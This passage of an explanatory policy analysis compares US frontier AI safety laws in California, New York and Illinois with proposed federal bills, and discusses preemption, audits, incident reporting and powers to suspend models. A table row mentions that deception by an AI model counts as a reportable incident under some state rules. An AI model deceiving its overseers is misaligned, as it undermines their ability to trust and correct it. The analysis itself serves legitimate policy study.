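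New York's final law is weaker than the bill's first version, but it didn't reduce the duties companies already had. New York had no frontier AI law before, and California's still applies alongside the new one. A developer already bound by SB 53 keeps all its existing duties and gets a shorter deadline, a registration requirement and a second regulator. The softening hurts people who would have benefited from the provisions New York dropped, such as employees there who may not be able to rely on California's whistleblower protections.

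### Do the state laws add up, or only the modest ones pass?

Dunne sees the three state laws as parts of one regime, apparently built on purpose. California contributed transparency, New York added incident reporting and an oversight office, and Illinois added the audit. On this reading, each new state makes the regime stricter.

Illinois's choices support this. It had two finished laws to copy from, California's and New York's. It took New York's 72-hour deadline over California's 15 days, along with New York's penalties and registration. It took whistleblower protections from California, since New York had none, and then added the audit. (The enacted law gives 72 hours, although CSIS lists Illinois among the states with a 15-day deadline.) Illinois took the milder option on at least two points. It used California's looser wording for the framework, and it did not explicitly give the state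 power to write detailed rules. Bullock considers the lack of that power the main reason the audit may disappoint.

A deliberate division of labour fits the evidence less well. California and New York both tried to include an outside check and dropped it under pressure. The states' efforts look like a coordinated set only because Illinois succeeded where the other two failed. CSIS reports that key state lawmakers coordinated, which helps explain the similar texts, but coordinating on definitions doesn't mean they planned for each state to add a layer.

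According to CSIS, the heaviest proposals fail, while modest ones that mirror industry practice become law. Bills lose their most controversial parts as they advance. SB 315 doesn't fit this account well, because its audit went beyond industry practice. CSIS could answer that a compliance audit is still modest, but if "modest" describes any proposal that passes, the account can't predict which proposals will become law.

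The claim holds up better if it is limited to procedures. States have imposed duties to write, publish, report, register and submit to audits, but they have so far refused to forbid a release or order a shutdown. Dunne is therefore right that procedures accumulate, but limits on what companies may build have not, as CSIS argues. Even if ten more states copied Illinois, their laws would still let a developer release any model that its own framework allowed.

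### Federal floors and ceilings

All of this assumes that states remain free to legislate. Federal preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, could end that freedom. Its effect depends on whether Congress sets a minimum standard that states may exceed or a maximum.

A federal floor is a national minimum that states can exceed, while a ceiling forbids them from requiring more. If Congress required one audit a year, Illinois could require a second under a floor but not under a ceiling. Congress can also set both at the same level, which creates a single national standard, or impose a ceiling with no floor. The ten-year moratorium that the Senate rejected in July 2025 was close to a ceiling with no floor, because it would have blocked most state AI laws and, in Bullock's words, replaced them with "essentially nothing".

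A developer that follows the strictest American rule everywhere will follow the toughest state's rule if federal law sets only a floor. If federal law sets a ceiling, Congress writes the strictest rule, and a state can no longer raise the standard for everyone else.

After the moratorium failed, President Trump tried to discourage state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state laws in court and outlined restrictions on federal funding for states with "onerous" laws. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the order set neither a floor nor a ceiling. Dunne credits it with rolling back or narrowing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas. But New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois followed in July. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue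 burdens", Biometric Update reports.

OpenAI's June plan proposed what it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the main contents of the three state laws into federal law and then preempt the states. A single federal law would give OpenAI some of the simplicity it failed to get from California in 2025.

Khan's main concern is that Congress could preempt state law before a federal regime is ready to replace it, leaving a period with neither. Preemption can take effect in a day, but a federal regime needs test methods, definitions and qualified auditors, many of which don't exist yet.

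### The Great American AI Act draft

Two days after OpenAI's plan, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would bar states for three years from keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. In exchange, it would create federal duties modelled on the state ones, some copied almost word for word from SB 53. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, would run the system.

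Accounts disagreed about whether the draft would override the state frontier laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not override SB 315, while the Future of Privacy Forum expected SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 to be the laws most affected. The confusion may come from the sponsors' wording. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists those three laws as ones the draft would "federalize", and puts two other California laws, on training data and watermarks, under the heading "preempt". But if Congress copies a state law and bars the state from enforcing the original, the state law is preempted, whichever term the sponsors use. State attorneys general could still enforce the federal version.

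The draft creates a ceiling, with new federal duties underneath it. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the Examiner that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and gives nothing in return. The first claim is accurate, but whether the draft gives nothing in return depends on how high the ceiling is, which varies by subject.

| Subject | Strictest state rule | June draft | Ceiling compared with the states |
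|---|---|---|---|
| Outside check | Yearly audit of compliance (Illinois) | Licensed verifier every six months, judging compliance and whether safeguards are adequate | Higher |
| Quality of frameworks | Ten topics "in detail" (New York) | Federal rules can set a minimum quality | Probably higher |
| Ordinary incident reports | 72 hours (New York, Illinois) | 15 days | Lower |
| Incidents that count | Most need injury or damage; some deception by a model also counts | No injury or damage needed; deception left out | Higher on one point, lower on the other |
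| Employees who report a danger that breaks no law | Protected (California) | Not protected | Lower, if preemption reaches California's rule |

The most striking provision is the outside check, because two legislatures had deleted it within the previous year and this version is stronger than any state had passed. The power to set a minimum quality would also address the complaint that a company can satisfy SB 53 with a thin document, for which Bullock cites xAI's as an example.

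Bullock still thought the draft would do more harm than good as written, because of how far the preemption might reach. "Specifically regulating" has no settled meaning in American law, and courts have tended to look at what a state law does rather than how legislators describe it. The Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law already governed. By the same logic, a state chatbot law might count as regulating development if a company could comply only by retraining its model.

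Bullock worries most about laws that have not been written yet. Risks will probably be greater in 2028 than in 2026, and states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. A three-year ceiling would block the only legislatures that have recently acted. The ceiling would at least be temporary, and if the preemption expired and Congress left the federal duties in place, those duties would become a floor.

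### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would prohibit states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States would keep their laws on children, generally applicable laws and rules for how people use AI. That answered part of Bullock's objection, and Trahan's office says it won over Public Knowledge, a technology policy group.

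Within those three areas it is still a ceiling. The Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte describes the aim as a uniform national standard that prevents a patchwork. According to the summary, the clause is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive. The summary mentions no expiry date.

The bill would raise the American standard in several ways:

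- Its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with a cyber weapon, so a human attacker who uses a model would count, unlike under a literal reading of SB 53.
- Its largest duties depend partly on spending. A company with $300 million in revenue that had spent $2 billion on AI over three years would fall below California's revenue line but count as a large developer here.
- Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit. The very largest, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also need a licensed verifier to judge at least every six months whether their safeguards are adequate.

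It would also let the federal government stop a model, a power that no state law grants. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. The first order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day.

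The routine checks are weaker than they seem. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer must answer a verifier's recommendations within 14 days, and the verifier then gives an opinion on the answer. The penalties in that section cover refusing access, missing reports and misleading statements, but they don't appear to cover a developer that files everything on time and declines to fix the problem, unless the danger is imminent, in which case the verifier must alert the Secretary within 72 hours.

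The bill also makes licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless their wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury. Bullock thought the fear of being sued was the only thing that would discourage lax auditing in Illinois. The FRONTIER Act relies on federal licensing instead, so deterrence would depend heavily on whether the Commerce Department was willing to revoke a licence.

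Khan's worry about timing also applies here. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and verification would become compulsory one year after it licensed the first verifier able to take a client. If the department took the full 180 days and then licensed a verifier, verification would become compulsory about 18 months after enactment. For a law enacted on 1 January 2027, that would be mid-2028, six months after Illinois's audits are due to begin. The separate yearly audit might start sooner, but if preemption took effect immediately, developers could go for a period without any outside check.

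### The Senate talks and the position in December

Senate majority leader John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, were meanwhile negotiating a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a September Reuters report based on Senate aides and others close to the talks. The draft would make developers design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The senators hadn't published a text, and they disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

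If that description is right, Congress has been considering a ceiling well above anything the states have passed. CSIS found that powers to stop a model were dropped early from state bills. That had not yet happened in Congress, but it still could, since state bills also looked tough at this stage. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported that the senators differed over how far to go, but called their bill the most likely route to action in 2026.

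On 19 November another bipartisan House group published its own outline, announced in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December, and developers still had to plan for New York's start date of 1 January 2027.

### Accepting another government's rules

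Legislatures could reduce the overlap without preemption by accepting each other's paperwork, but the three state laws allow deference only to an equivalent federal rule. If Congress set a minimum standard, a developer might satisfy some state duties by meeting equivalent federal ones. A federal deadline of 15 days would be hard to treat as equivalent to New York's 72 hours. This kind of deference therefore protects stricter state rules, which a federal ceiling would remove.

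Europe changed its rules less in 2026 and kept its timetable for general-purpose models. But the Commission is reviewing its threshold of 10^25 operations, and raising it could soften the rules considerably without changing the duties themselves. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI of three models above 10^26 operations and about 15 between 10^25 and 10^26. If the Commission adopted the American threshold of 10^26, the roughly 15 models below it would no longer be presumed to pose a systemic risk, though the AI Office could still designate them individually.
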